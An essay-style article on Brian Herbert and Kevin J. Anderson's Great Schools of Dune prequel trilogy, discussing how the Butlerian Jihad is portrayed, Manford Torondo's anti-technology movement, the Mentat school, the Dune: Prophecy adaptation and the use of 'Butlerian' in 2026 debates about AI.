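# Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson's Great Schools of Dune trilogy and the backlash against technology after the Butlerian Jihad

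## From Frank Herbert's ban on thinking machines to a story about its aftermath (1965–2012)

The Great Schools of Dune is a trilogy of science fiction novels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson: *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), *Mentats of Dune* (2014) and *Navigators of Dune* (2016). The books are prequels set about 10,000 years before *Dune* (1965), by Brian Herbert's father, Frank Herbert (1920–1986). Humans have won the Butlerian Jihad, a war in which they destroyed the thinking machines, meaning computers and robots that reason for themselves. After the war, a mass movement sets out to destroy most of the remaining technology, an industrialist fights the movement, and new schools train people to do the work that computers used to do.

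The novels depend on a good deal of earlier fiction, some by Frank Herbert and some by Brian Herbert and Anderson, and the two sets of stories are not easy to reconcile.

### The war as Frank Herbert described it

*Dune* has starships and energy shields but no computers. Its rulers are advised by Mentats, people trained in calculation, memory and forecasting. Navigators, whose bodies have been changed by the drug spice, foresee safe paths for its starships. Frank Herbert explains this arrangement by the Butlerian Jihad, which he wrote very little about. *Dune notes*, an undated collection of quotations and arguments on the essayist Gwern's website, gathers many of the passages that mention it.

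The glossary of *Dune* defines the jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It began 201 years before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which later monopolized space travel, and lasted 93 years. It produced a commandment that people still read in their scripture in the time of Paul Atreides, the hero of *Dune*: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Early in the novel, an old woman of the Bene Gesserit, a politically powerful women's school, tells Paul that people once let machines think for them in the hope of becoming free, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them."

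The masters in her account are human. She adds that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, and that people then founded schools to train human talents. The main surviving schools are the Bene Gesserit and the Spacing Guild. Brian Herbert and Anderson based three novels on that remark.

Frank Herbert returned to the war only briefly in the sequels, and mostly wrote about the attitudes involved. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor Leto II, who remembers the lives of his ancestors, says that the target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says people had let machines take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood they need to make judgments. A preacher in one of Leto's inherited memories complains of things that "destroy us as humans", which is different from killing people.

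Frank Herbert had a similar fear about heroes. Tim O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* (1981), a critical study, quotes his theory that superheroes are disastrous for humans, because even an infallible one sets things in motion that fallible people inherit. The damage starts with people "turning over their judgment and decision-making faculties to a superhero". Paul's history lesson is more or less the same argument, with a computer in place of the superhero.

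### The Legends of Dune trilogy (2002–2004)

Brian Herbert and Anderson told the full story of the war in *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), *The Machine Crusade* (2003) and *The Battle of Corrin* (2004). According to the publisher's description of the first book on Goodreads, the enemy is Omnius, a computer network that rules over human slaves. Below Omnius are the cymeks, human brains in armed machine bodies, who once held power and keep plotting to regain it. Serena Butler, from the free planet Salusa Secundus, and her betrothed, the soldier Xavier Harkonnen, dream of freeing the slaves. Vorian Atreides, the son of the cymek Agamemnon, is proud to serve the machines. Omnius loses patience with both the disobedient humans and the scheming cymeks and decides that it no longer needs people, so humanity must win or die out. Vorian changes sides and becomes a war hero. The war ends at Corrin, where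 humans destroy the last of the thinking machines.

In this version nobody needs a theory of human dignity to join the jihad. People fight because the alternative is extermination.

Reviewers disagreed about how much of Frank Herbert's philosophy was missing from *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad*. Publishers Weekly found "philosophical musings that would make the elder Herbert proud". Stephen Bedard, in *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad – Review*, liked the novel as more traditional science fiction and thought its writers were sensible not to imitate Frank Herbert's metaphysics. A blog review, *Star Wars stole from Dune; now Dune steals from Star Wars* (2026), compared the novel to a Star Wars novelization with the philosophy and religion left out.

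### Whether the prequels changed the meaning of the jihad

Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* makes the fans' objection that the jihad grew out of fear of whoever designed and controlled the machines, not out of an attempt by robots to eradicate humans. In this reading, dependence on computers had produced a ruling class of technocrats. If it is right, the Legends trilogy replaces a warning about human power and dependence with a robot uprising, a plot that was already common in science fiction.

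*Dune notes* makes a more detailed case from the text. It argues that people who had barely survived a murderous computer would ban only autonomous computers, whereas the slogan Frank Herbert gave the victors, "Man may not be replaced", answers a different grievance. In *Dune Messiah* (1969), the narrator recalls that an artificial intelligence once "guided" humanity, which would be an oddly gentle verb for slavery. A character in one of the last novels attributes the jihad to "mob motivation", which suits an ideological revolt better than a fight for survival.

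The cleverest argument concerns Paul's sister Alia, who carries the memories of ancestors from the time of the war. In *Children of Dune* (1976) she wishes for a compliant machine to advise her instead of a Mentat, because "You could never distrust a machine." If her ancestors had lived under Omnius, she would know that such a powerful adviser can turn on people, and her wish would make no sense. The argument is probably weaker than it seems, because Alia is losing her mind in that novel and her judgment is poor on most subjects.

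The glossary, however, lists conscious robots among the jihad's enemies, and in *God Emperor of Dune* a young woman has a vision of machines hunting the last humans through their burrows. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Herbert, Frank*, Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966) ends with a starship's AI concluding that it is God. He was therefore willing to write about dangerous machines. But the hunting machines belong to a future that Leto is trying to prevent, and Frank Herbert never put anything like them into the history of the jihad.

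The Legends books also keep more of the original idea than their critics allow. The cymeks are human minds that ruled through machines and then lost their power to a computer, Omnius. The history lesson in *Dune* fits the first half of that story. Someone telling it ten thousand years later might have left out the second half, though Omnius would have been hard to forget.

Brian Herbert and Anderson both cite Frank Herbert's papers in support of their novels. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Brian Herbert* (2018), Herbert said that the new novels "follow the Dune canon that Frank Herbert established" and draw on his father's published writings and notes. He said that the material he found ran to more than 1,000 pages, and that he compiled a 600-page concordance to the series before he began writing his own books. He gave AMC's Clayton Neuman a similar account in August 2009,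 describing a 30-page outline for a seventh Dune novel from his father's safe-deposit boxes and another 1,000 pages of working notes from the attic. In an undated answer to a reader in *Ask the Author*, Anderson named the Butlerian Jihad trilogy among the books that used this material.

Sceptical fans have collected such statements, from 1999 onwards, in *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"*. The existence of notes matters less than whether Frank Herbert described a computer tyrant in them, and in these interviews neither author points to a page where he did. *Dune notes* quotes Willis McNelly, the editor of *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), on a rival plan. He recalled that Frank Herbert had agreed to write a prequel about the jihad with him, following the encyclopedia's account, but died before they could. McNelly admitted that he had no written notes from Herbert about it, so his claim is no better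 documented than Brian Herbert and Anderson's.

*Without Me You're Nothing: The Essential Guide to Home Computers* (1980), which Frank Herbert wrote with the computer professional Max Barnard, is better evidence of his opinions. In the passages that *Dune notes* reproduces, they dismiss the idea that computer intelligence will one day defeat human intelligence as a scare story that "makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen." They reject the name "electronic brains", blame the way people use their tools and "the beliefs we invest in them", and question the power structures that have grown up around such systems.

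In *The Home Computer Handbook*, a hostile Ansible review of the British edition, David Langford called the book a mess but reported the same message, that computers are not intelligent and do only what people tell them. He also mocked its promise that symbiosis with home computers would be mankind's next evolutionary leap, an idea sharply at odds with the commandment in *Dune*. The critic William Touponce, quoted in the blog post *Without Me You're Nothing* (2018), saw the same impulse in the novel and the manual, Herbert's wish to give readers his powers of analysis rather than pose as a prophet.

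A guide to home computers can't establish what happened in an imaginary war, and the remark about good drama can also be used to defend the prequels, since they are drama. Still, in both the manual and the novels, Frank Herbert took dependence seriously, along with the people who profit from it. The critics are right about his emphasis, but their complaint is weaker against the Great Schools books, because Omnius is gone by then and most of those who coerce others are human.

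The robot version has still taken hold. In the Harper's essay *The Gods of Logic* (2024), Benjamín Labatut quotes the line about other men with machines and notes that Frank Herbert only faintly outlined the jihad. Yet Labatut describes it as a last stand against conscious computers and robots that had almost entirely enslaved humanity.

### How the co-authors planned the schools trilogy

Brian Herbert treats these warnings as compatible. When a reader asked him in the Science Fiction Book Club interview what message his father had meant to convey, he listed three: distrust political leaders, care for the environment and "beware of thinking machines". He added to the first that charismatic leaders can take their followers off the edge of a cliff, a warning that bears on the schools trilogy at least as much as the one about machines. When another reader compared the jihad to the Terminator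 films, with their armies of robot soldiers, Brian Herbert replied that he had noticed the similarity himself and that *Dune* came first.

Frank Herbert's dislike of reformers with a single solution also fits the story his successors later told. He told Pat Stone of Mother Earth News in 1981 that he most distrusted people who wanted to improve others' lives but could think of "only one course of action". He complained that too many environmentalists thought getting rid of a single pollutant would solve everything.

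The co-authors plot together and then divide the chapters. In *A chat with Kevin J. Anderson* (2009), Anderson said that he and Brian Herbert spend a few days talking through the story, then expand it into a chapter-by-chapter outline. Brian Herbert, a sociology graduate, told the Science Fiction Book Club that he tends to draft the more philosophical storylines, such as those about the Bene Gesserit, while Anderson, who has a physics degree, drafts the more scientific ones. Each then rewrites the other's chapters.

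In August 2009, Brian Herbert told Neuman that his father had mentioned five schools and that three books would cover them, one each on the Sisterhood, the Mentats and the Swordmasters. Navigators later replaced the Swordmasters. Anderson (2010) made the firm announcement on 15 July in a blog post, *Brainstorming THE SISTERHOOD OF DUNE*, promising the origins of the Bene Gesserit, the Mentats, the Suk doctors and the Spacing Guild against a background of "continuing anti-technology fervor". The pair already had an 84-chapter outline, which ran to over 100 pages by August, according to *Writing on the Colorado Trail* (Anderson, 2010).

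*Sisterhood* came out in January 2012, although Anderson later recalled the date as fall 2011 in *Brainstorming NAVIGATORS OF DUNE*. *Mentats* followed in March 2014 and *Navigators* on 13 September 2016. The publisher introduced an excerpt from *Navigators* by promising a battle in which "reason faces off against fanaticism". Anderson did not include the schools trilogy in his list of books that drew on Frank Herbert's papers, and he added that he and Brian Herbert had used most of the material by then. The trilogy is probably more their own invention than the earlier prequels were.

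Neither Brian Herbert nor Kevin J. Anderson seems to have commented publicly on real AI between 2023 and 2026, though a podcast or convention talk could easily contain such a comment. Westword's *First Season of Dune: Prophecy*, a December 2024 interview with Anderson about the television series that adapts *Sisterhood*, has nothing on the subject. His closest comment on banning a technology came much earlier, shortly before *The Battle of Corrin* appeared, when he told Claire White that if President Bush would not fund stem cell research, Japan would do it first and collect the patents. He called expecting everybody in the world to stop "just dumb thinking". In the novels he began to outline in 2010, a movement tries to impose a technological ban on every world.

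### The situation when *Sisterhood of Dune* opens

*Sisterhood of Dune* begins 83 years after the Battle of Corrin, according to the book description on PaperBackSwap. Humans are "torn between rejection of all technology and using machines to improve their lives", in the words of Publishers Weekly's review. Vorian Atreides, kept alive by a life-extending treatment, has turned his back on the capital. The Harkonnens live in exile on the planet Lankiveil and blame him for their ruin.

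The Imperium is the young interstellar empire that Faykan Butler founded after the war. His family rules it under the name Corrino. The Butlerians are the followers of Manford Torondo, who wants to extend the ban on thinking machines to most other technology. Their chief opponent is Josef Venport. His shipping, banking and spice company, Venport Holdings (VenHold), is the only company with Navigators.

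The schools are new and have few defences. Raquella Berto-Anirul leads the Sisterhood, which will become the Bene Gesserit. The Suk school trains doctors. Gilbertus Albans teaches Mentats to think without computers and secretly shelters his former teacher, the robot Erasmus.

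## Sisterhood of Dune (2012): how a ban on thinking machines becomes a war on technology

Manford Torondo is too young to have fought in the war. In the published opening chapters of *Sisterhood of Dune*, he hates thinking machines mainly on behalf of his ancestors. The machines captured the people of Moroko, his family's planet, and then killed them all with plagues. His great-great-grandparents survived only because they were away on business.

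A human opponent of the anti-machine movement set off a bomb that killed its leader, Rayna Butler, and blew off Torondo's legs. She blessed him before she died. The doctors called his survival a miracle, and he believed them and took over the movement. He thinks of himself as "half a man, twice the leader."

Seventeen years later he has turned Rayna into something like a saint. He commissions gilded icons of her, and before blowing up an enemy ship he kisses one and has it placed on the control panel. His creed, "The mind of man is holy", came to him in what he believes was a vision from God. His followers repeat it over the radio as a blessing, and a person could share their faith without having any opinion about computers.

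Torondo goes into action in a leather harness on the shoulders of Anari Idaho, a Swordmaster (an elite fighter). She thinks he can do no wrong, but she overrules him once for his own safety, when he wants to board a ship before her team has checked it. His authority has almost no other limit in the chapter.

### The derelict fleet

Swordmasters have spent decades hunting down the remains of the machine empire, and they find less and less. As the novel opens, the Mentat Gilbertus Albans has worked out where 25 robot warships are drifting. The ships were on their way to attack a human star system when Omnius fell, and the people there never knew. Torondo arrives with six small ships. Anari points out that they could destroy the fleet from a distance, but he wants to see the "machine demons" first. He tells her there is no risk, because Omnius is dead.

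Torondo knows that the ships can't hurt anyone by themselves. Blowing them up still makes practical sense, because they work and salvagers would gladly refit them, Josef Venport's company above all. But he also refuses to use the scrap because it is "contaminated". Metal from a robot's hull can't compute anything, so he is now objecting to what the machines have touched rather than what they can do. The hold contains the skeletons of at least fifty captives whom the machines left to starve or suffocate, which probably explains his disgust better than any theory of technology.

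He also has an audience in mind, since dead fleets are easy targets and make good symbolic victories "when properly filmed and broadcast". But he has begun to worry about corruption and temptation in the Imperium, and he thinks he may soon have to redirect his followers' fervour and order "another necessary cleansing among the populations". The word "another" implies that he has already ordered at least one.

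The definition of the enemy widens several times in this chapter. Omnius and its armies are gone, so the enemy becomes their empty ships, and then the metal in the ships. Anari hacks a deactivated combat robot to pieces and fondly recalls destroying hundreds like it at the Swordmaster School on Ginaz, which still orders working ones for its trainees. Torondo replies that Ginaz has too many, and that "There is no useful purpose for any sophisticated machine." Anari is hurt that her old school, which trained people to kill robots, is now under suspicion for owning them.

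The people who salvage machines come next, followed by everyone who has grown used to comfort. The chapter opens with a quotation from Torondo's book *The Only Path*, where he declares the war over and names a more insidious enemy, "human weakness for technology". Everybody has some of this weakness, so the enemy will never disappear, but Torondo can only attack it where people live.

He is both sincere and calculating. He prays for the dead captives when no camera seems to be on him, but a few pages earlier he thinks of his followers' anger as a supply that he must direct. The combination makes him more believable than the publisher's description of the Butlerians as "mobs, millions strong".

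### Torondo's slippery slope

Torondo's argument is better than his methods. He argues that humans spent a thousand years as slaves, and that within a few generations of winning their freedom they have started to make exceptions for some machines. They concede that one machine was bad but say a slightly different one is acceptable. Torondo calls this "a slippery slope" and refuses to draw "artificial lines" between safe and unsafe technology.

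The strongest version of Torondo's argument against exceptions is roughly that the people who ask for one usually stand to profit from it, so they are poor judges of the danger. Each exception then becomes the starting point for the next request, and nobody can tell in advance which machine will be one too many. Permitting the wrong machine could end a planet's freedom for another thousand years, which is far worse than the inconvenience of banning a harmless one. Torondo has a precedent in the cymeks, who lost their power to Omnius.

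An argument of this kind works only if something pushes people from each step to the next and nothing can stop them on the way. Torondo has good evidence of the push, since more than half of Venport's ships are refurbished machine vessels and Venport won't hear any criticism of them. His evidence that nothing can stop it is much weaker. After 83 years, the exceptions he complains about have put many refurbished starships into service but have not led to a new Omnius. A refitted ship with a human pilot is on the permitted side of the line that Frank Herbert's commandment draws. That line is artificial, but so is the voting age, and countries that lowered it from 21 to 18 have not gone on to give small children the vote.

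A defender could reply that a line around thinking machines has to be far more reliable than a voting age, because thinking machines have enslaved people. This seems to me a good reason for a wide safety margin around computers, but it is a poor reason to blow up scrap metal.

The argument would also condemn technology that Torondo himself uses. He travels by starship, watches the operation on screens, talks to his captains over a comm system and sets his explosives with timers. His crew even restart the contaminated robot flagship's own life-support system so that he can breathe on board. He could answer, with good reason, that none of these devices thinks, but he won't accept that kind of distinction from anybody else. If he relies on it, he concedes that some machines are acceptable and makes himself the judge of which ones.

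He might also argue that his exceptions are necessary, since nobody can hunt warships without ships. Armies do make such exceptions in wartime. But his war is now against a human weakness, so the emergency that justifies his exceptions has no end.

The Butlerians are also on a slippery slope. Each purge goes a little further than the last, and Torondo has no principle for deciding when to stop. Of the two slides, his has visibly gone further.

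### The Sisterhood's hidden computers

Torondo says in the first chapter that the Mentat School "proves that human brains are superior to thinking machines." The second chapter contradicts him when Raquella Berto-Anirul, on the jungle planet Rossak, leads a young recruit, Valya Harkonnen, through a hologram of a rock wall and into a cavern full of working computers.

The computers hold the Sisterhood's breeding records. The Sorceresses of Rossak, telepathic women who once dominated the planet, had always kept genetic records to find the best matches for their children. When Omnius's plagues were killing whole populations, they expanded these records into a catalogue of human bloodlines, which now covers people on thousands of planets. Raquella explains that not even a trained Mentat could memorize it all. The computers also project how bloodlines would combine over generations. Nothing in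 the scene suggests that they reason for themselves, but Valya's first reaction is to call them thinking machines, and Raquella agrees that they are strictly forbidden.

Raquella has pressing reasons to use them. She is the only Reverend Mother, a woman who has survived a lethal poison and gained the memories of her ancestors, and every candidate who has tried to follow her has failed. The novel introduces her at the funeral of the latest candidate. Only 81 Sorceresses remain, and the youngest of pure blood is about thirty. It is easy to sympathize with Raquella, which is roughly how Torondo says exceptions get made. Valya is terrified for a few moments, then becomes interested and practical.

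His suspicion is also correct in a more important way. Raquella says that the Sisterhood can use the database to predict humanity's future and "perhaps even guide it", though nobody outside the cavern has agreed to this. The old woman in *Dune* warns Paul about this kind of power when she speaks of "other men with machines", and she belongs to the order that Raquella is founding. According to plot summaries of the rest of the novel, the Sisterhood also conspires against Emperor Salvador Corrino because it fears that a tyrant may descend from him. Presumably the fear comes from the same projections.

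Valya predicts that if the Butlerians find out about the computers, "they will raze the school and kill every last Sister", and Raquella agrees. About eleven hundred Sisters live and train on Rossak, some of them children, and very few have ever seen the computers. This also makes the original problem worse, because a total ban backed by the threat of massacre gives the Sisters every reason to hide the most ambitious computing project in the Imperium. If they could legally own a records computer, outsiders could at least demand to inspect it.

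This account of the Sisterhood's split relies on summaries rather than on the published chapters. Some Sisters sympathize with the Butlerians and correctly suspect that Raquella's inner circle is using computers. Raquella thwarts them with Valya's help, but the order divides. In the second novel, *Mentats of Dune* (2014), according to Kirkus Reviews, Reverend Mother Dorotea leads a group of estranged Sisters who profess loyalty to the Corrinos and the Butlerians, while the dying Raquella tries to rebuild her school and heal the split.

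Dorotea makes it harder to see the dispute as a conflict between reason and fanaticism. She is a trained Mentat and a trusted adviser to the emperor, and the Sisters on her side are right that their leaders have deceived them.

### What reviewers made of Torondo

The same Kirkus review of the second book best sums up the Butlerians. It says they have turned a "not-unreasonable" ban on thinking machines into "an unreasoning hatred of all technology", while relying on technology themselves. This seems right, though "unreasoning" is a little unfair to Torondo, who has a reason and repeats it often. But his reason applies to all technology, including the spaceships he needs, so he has to ignore it when he uses them.

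Reviewers of *Sisterhood* tended to find the theme more interesting than the characters. Kirkus Reviews described the Butlerians as fanatics whom even the emperor fears. It praised the plot but complained of flat prose and characters without much personality. It conceded the nickname "McDune" but thought the magic of Frank Herbert's universe lingered. Publishers Weekly called the novel "shallow but fun" and took its message to be that any set of ideals can turn into fanaticism. That message would apply to Raquella, who keeps sending young women to their deaths to improve humanity, as well as to people who hate machines.

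Fantasy Literature's reviewer noticed that the Butlerians either didn't see their own use of technology or made excuses for it. The reviewer liked how principles turned into fanaticism and hypocrisy but thought the book handled this too simply. The short chapters added to the problem because they leave each character so quickly.

Pauline Finch, who reviewed the novel for Bookreporter, was most interested in the conflict between technology and religious purity. She had wanted to read about the origins of the Bene Gesserit and felt she was "still waiting for the promised Sisterhood". She suggested that Herbert and Anderson should have built the book around the conflict over technology instead. The opening chapters support her view, because Torondo's beliefs and Raquella's secret are much more interesting together than either would be alone.

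### What *Dune: Prophecy* kept and dropped

The first season of HBO's television adaptation, *Dune: Prophecy* (2024), has six episodes and centres on Valya Harkonnen and her sister Tula, both now Reverend Mothers. In *Review of Dune: Prophecy, Season 1* (2025), Giaime Lazzari describes a story about how the Sisterhood gains power in an empire of male-dominated noble houses. The series keeps the novel's breeding programme and the Harkonnens' grievances, but the emperor is Javicco Corrino instead of Salvador. Lazzari stresses the Sisters' work as truthsayers, who tell the great houses when someone is lying, and presents this as a human answer to the loss of intelligent machines.

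Torondo and his mass movement don't appear in Lazzari's account. The main enforcer of the ban is a soldier, Desmond Hart, who has a mysterious power to burn people from the inside. In the first two episodes, as Gavia Baker-Whitelaw described them for GamesRadar+ in November 2024, a nine-year-old boy, Pruwet Richese, brings a robotic toy to his engagement party and horrifies the guests. The emperor overlooks this, but Hart kills the boy and later calls the death "justice". Before Hart confesses, the empress is ready to believe that the toy killed the boy.

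The toy is as harmless as Torondo's derelict fleet, and Hart immediately turns on its owner. The series still shows the ban widening, but it loses most of Torondo's politics. One man with a supernatural weapon doesn't need to hold a movement together, film his victories or find his followers something new to destroy.

The series also mixes the two versions of the war. Baker-Whitelaw compared the prologue, in which a giant crab-like robot attacks soldiers, to the *Terminator* films. But when the showrunner, Alison Schapker, talked to Variety about ChatGPT, she worried about people "totally giving over their thinking", which is much closer to Frank Herbert's version.

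### "Butlerian" in the AI debate of 2026

Schapker's comparison has since become common, and people now use "Butlerian" in arguments about real AI. They nearly always mean Frank Herbert's jihad rather than Torondo's movement.

James Pethokoukis (2026) collected several examples in October in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*. The journalist Michael Cuenco had called for a jihad against AI in *Compact* magazine in 2023, hoping that it would unite everyone who stood to lose from the technology. The AI critic Émile P. Torres had recently predicted that crowds would fight a "posthuman elite" in a Butlerian jihad, bloody if necessary. Pethokoukis traces the idea to Frank Herbert and would rather Americans learned from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. He reads them as showing that the greater danger in a crisis is that frightened people will act rashly.

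In *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, Charles McBryde (2026) specifies that he means the books by Frank Herbert "rather than by his literary failson Brian Herbert." He wrote in May, when social media users were joking that Pope Leo XIV had declared the Butlerian Jihad with his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. McBryde thinks they misread the phrase. Like the fans who object to the prequels, he sees the jihad as a revolt against human masters, and he says Frank Herbert never meant it as a licence for vigilantes. He may be too quick to dismiss Brian Herbert, since *Sisterhood of Dune* is largely about people who treat the jihad as that kind of licence.

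McBryde was prompted by a real attack on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that he had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, and credited the finding to communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. McBryde had seen the name in the Guardian. Longview Investigations, whose journalists interviewed Moreno-Gama in January, found him on the server of the protest group Stop AI under a slightly different name, "Butlerian Jihad".

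PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, said the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home had no role in the organization and had posted about 34 messages on its forum, none of them an explicit call for violence, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Stop AI said he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting when told it would, Clare Duffy reported for CNN in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that he faced state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

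It isn't clear from the username which books Moreno-Gama had in mind. Frank Herbert coined the phrase, but Brian Herbert and Anderson used it as the title of a novel, and the Longview journalist says only that Moreno-Gama is "apparently" a Dune fan. These reports don't connect him with Torondo or the schools trilogy.

Pethokoukis also compares Frank Herbert's commandment to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. The comparison fits the commandment, which forbids one kind of machine, but not Torondo, who would regard a ban on superintelligence alone as another artificial line between permitted and forbidden technology.

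## Mentats of Dune (2014): a school that trains people to replace computers

The Mentat School on Lampadas, where Torondo has his headquarters, is his best evidence that people can do without computers. *Mentats of Dune* follows the school's founder, Gilbertus Albans, as he tries to keep Torondo's approval and eventually loses it.

Pak (2026), in *Mentats Explained*, quotes the glossary of *Dune*, where Frank Herbert calls Mentats "human computers". They calculate and advise, and Irtenkauf (2025) points out in *Das Computer-Dilemma* that they also act as a political memory, ready with information about anyone who comes to court.

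Albans does this in the novel's opening chapter, which the Tor/Forge Blog published. Before stepping forward to meet Prince Roderick Corrino, the Emperor's brother, he recalls Roderick's wife, four children, temperament and influence over the Emperor, all without a noticeable pause. He then works out that an old woman, Lady Orenna, has come too because she is close to Roderick's sister, who lives at the school.

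Frank Herbert's Mentats are best at working out explanations from facts. According to the Dune Wiki, they cultivate a "naïve mind", free of preconceptions, to find the pattern in data and forecast what will probably happen next.

### How the school trains a Mentat

The school stands at the edge of a marsh lake full of predators. Albans chose the site because he believes danger and isolation help his students concentrate. The tallest building has a rooftop observatory without telescopes, where students count the stars and memorize their patterns as a recall exercise.

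In another exercise, students on Lampadas cross a swamp on stepping-stones that lie just below the surface of the brown water, among channels and hidden pits. Students who have memorized the position of every stone can cross safely, but some slip. Irtenkauf traces the Mentats' training back to the memory techniques of antiquity, in which a speaker imagined a house and placed the parts of a speech in its rooms. In the swamp exercise, students have to remember a real place instead.

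Albans has just assured Roderick that the school can protect all its students. As Roderick watches, a reptile seizes a student on the crossing and drags her under. Memorizing the stones could not have helped her, because she still wouldn't have known where the reptile was. Albans doesn't let himself show any emotion.

Estimation is the safest skill in the chapter. Before Roderick's shuttle lands, trainees burn the grass off the landing field while his sister, Anna Corrino, watches from the observatory. A poison damaged her mind at the Sisterhood's school on Rossak, and her family hopes that Mentat techniques will help her. She asks Albans how many flies the fire is killing. She explains that she could estimate the number of blades of grass from the area of the field, and then the number of flies from the grass. Albans suggests adding the spiders that eat the flies, and she calls the result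 a "cascade projection".

Neither of them gives figures, so these are invented for illustration. Suppose the field covers 5,000 square metres, with 2,000 blades of grass in each. That makes 10 million blades. With one fly for every 500 blades and one spider for every 40 flies, there are 20,000 flies and 500 spiders.

Anna could measure the field, but the other three figures are guesses, and their errors multiply. If each guess doubles the answer, the final figure is eight times too high. Usually some of the errors cancel out. If each guess is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the answer is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power of √3). The true number of spiders is then probably between about 150 and 1,660, which is a wide range but rules out a dozen or a million.

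Anna then remarks that the number doesn't matter, because the grass will grow back, the flies and spiders will return, and the trainees will have to clear the field again. Her forecast is the best in the scene. It needs no arithmetic, and someone who could only calculate would not have made it. It also fits what Paul Atreides calls the First Law of Mentat in *Dune*, which Pak quotes: "Understanding must move with the flow of the process."

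### A headmaster raised by a robot

Albans tells Roderick that every graduate "demonstrates that computers are unnecessary", and that Torondo applauds the school for this reason. His claim about computers is too strong. Mentats can replace computers as advisers, but no Mentat could memorize all of the Sisterhood's breeding records, and the school itself still needs machines. It protects itself with a hidden shield grid and underwater electronics, and Albans talks to his staff through a radio in his ear.

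His secret is much worse than the electronics. Dune Wiki's *Gilbertus Albans* summarizes his childhood, from the Legends of Dune trilogy. Omnius bet that the robot Erasmus could never turn a feral human child into a logical person. Erasmus picked Gilbertus, the wildest boy he could find among the slaves, and drugged him to drive out his habits. Kindness and rewards failed, but strict supervision and punishment worked. Erasmus taught him to organize his thoughts as a computer does, to remember everything and to follow several lines of thought at once. He nicknamed the boy "Mentat", from "mentor", "mentee" and "mentation".

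Erasmus grew attached to his pupil Albans and gave him a life-extending treatment when he was about 20. Albans escaped from the Battle of Corrin with the robot's memory core, which holds Erasmus's mind. He is now nearly two centuries old and dusts grey into his hair to look older. He still hides the core at the school and draws on Erasmus's experience, and not even his students know.

Frank Herbert named Albans as the founder of the Mentats in *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), but the Dune Wiki attributes his training by Erasmus to the prequels, so Brian Herbert and Anderson added the irony themselves. Their publisher, Simon & Schuster, says the school teaches "the efficient techniques of thinking machines", which Albans could never have advertised.

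The lethal swamp may also reflect Erasmus's influence. Albans learned to think under threat of punishment, and he has built a school where a mistake can kill. This connection isn't stated in the opening chapter, and many human schools have been brutal without any robot's influence. But Erasmus might well have affected the students through Albans's view of how much suffering a good education justifies.

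### Whether human computers honour the ban

Taken literally, the commandment against machines in the likeness of a human mind doesn't apply to Mentats, because it restricts what people may build. Albans instead trains human minds to work like machines.

The purpose of the ban is harder to satisfy because it depends on which version of the war one accepts. If the danger was a computer that exterminates people, Mentats are an excellent solution, because a Mentat can't copy himself across a thousand planets or take control of a robot army.

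If the danger was dependence on computers, the case for training people to replace them is still fairly good. Kennedy (2021) argues in *The Softer Side of Dune* that the memory of enslavement makes orders of enhanced humans, including the Mentats, seem "necessary and natural". An article in Reactor calls the rise of these orders a revolution in human augmentation, which would let humanity direct its own development.

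But the development is very uneven. A nobleman who hires a Mentat doesn't learn to reason any better than one who owned a computer, since he still doesn't do the thinking himself. According to the Dune Wiki, few people have the talent and most Mentats work for the powerful. The old woman in *Dune* complained that machines allowed some men to enslave others, and a ruler with a monopoly on good forecasts could probably do the same with Mentats.

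A passage from Frank Herbert's *Dune Messiah*, included in *Dune notes*, says that people's distrust of computers "colored the human computer as well". Another describes a Mentat as a mind and nervous system "fitted to the tasks" of the hated devices. A third concerns a man who pays lip-service to the ban but is "served by mentats and prodigious filing systems" and prefers statistics to individuals. He owns no thinking machine, but he has the machine-attitude that Leto II says the jihad targeted.

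In *Children of Dune*, Alia longs for a compliant machine because she is tired of the limitations of her Mentat, Duncan Idaho. Those limitations are much of the reason to use a person, since Idaho can have doubts about what Alia wants and decide not to help her.

This suggests that people can learn to calculate like computers without violating the ban, but they evade it if they agree to be used like computers. It matters less that the lessons came from a machine. If Greek and Roman orators could train their memories without robots, the technique itself isn't tainted, and anyone who condemned it for its source would be repeating Torondo's mistake about the scrap metal. But Albans violates even the narrowest version of the ban by hiding a working robot mind and asking it for advice. He depends on a thinking machine to run a school that supposedly shows nobody needs one.

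### A tool and never an advocate

Albans teaches that a Mentat should never be a commentator or an advocate, only "a tool, an analytical device to offer guidance and projections". A reasonable argument for this is that an adviser who wants a war will be tempted to find the odds favourable, and an employer who suspects this will stop trusting the forecast. Auditors stay independent of their clients for similar reasons.

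Unlike a tool, however, an auditor can refuse to sign false accounts. The Dune Wiki describes Frank Herbert's ordinary Mentats as working within ethical limits. For employers who didn't want those limits, the Bene Tleilax, a people skilled in altering human beings, could supply a "twisted" Mentat without them. Albans's rule, taken literally, would make all his graduates a little more like twisted Mentats.

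Albans also has a less scholarly motive. He has noticed that controversial people tend not to live long. In an earlier term, during a hypothetical debate with students, he suggested that thinking machines might not be as terrible as Butlerian propaganda claimed. He and the school barely survived the backlash. He has been quiet and conciliatory ever since, and has taught his students the same caution.

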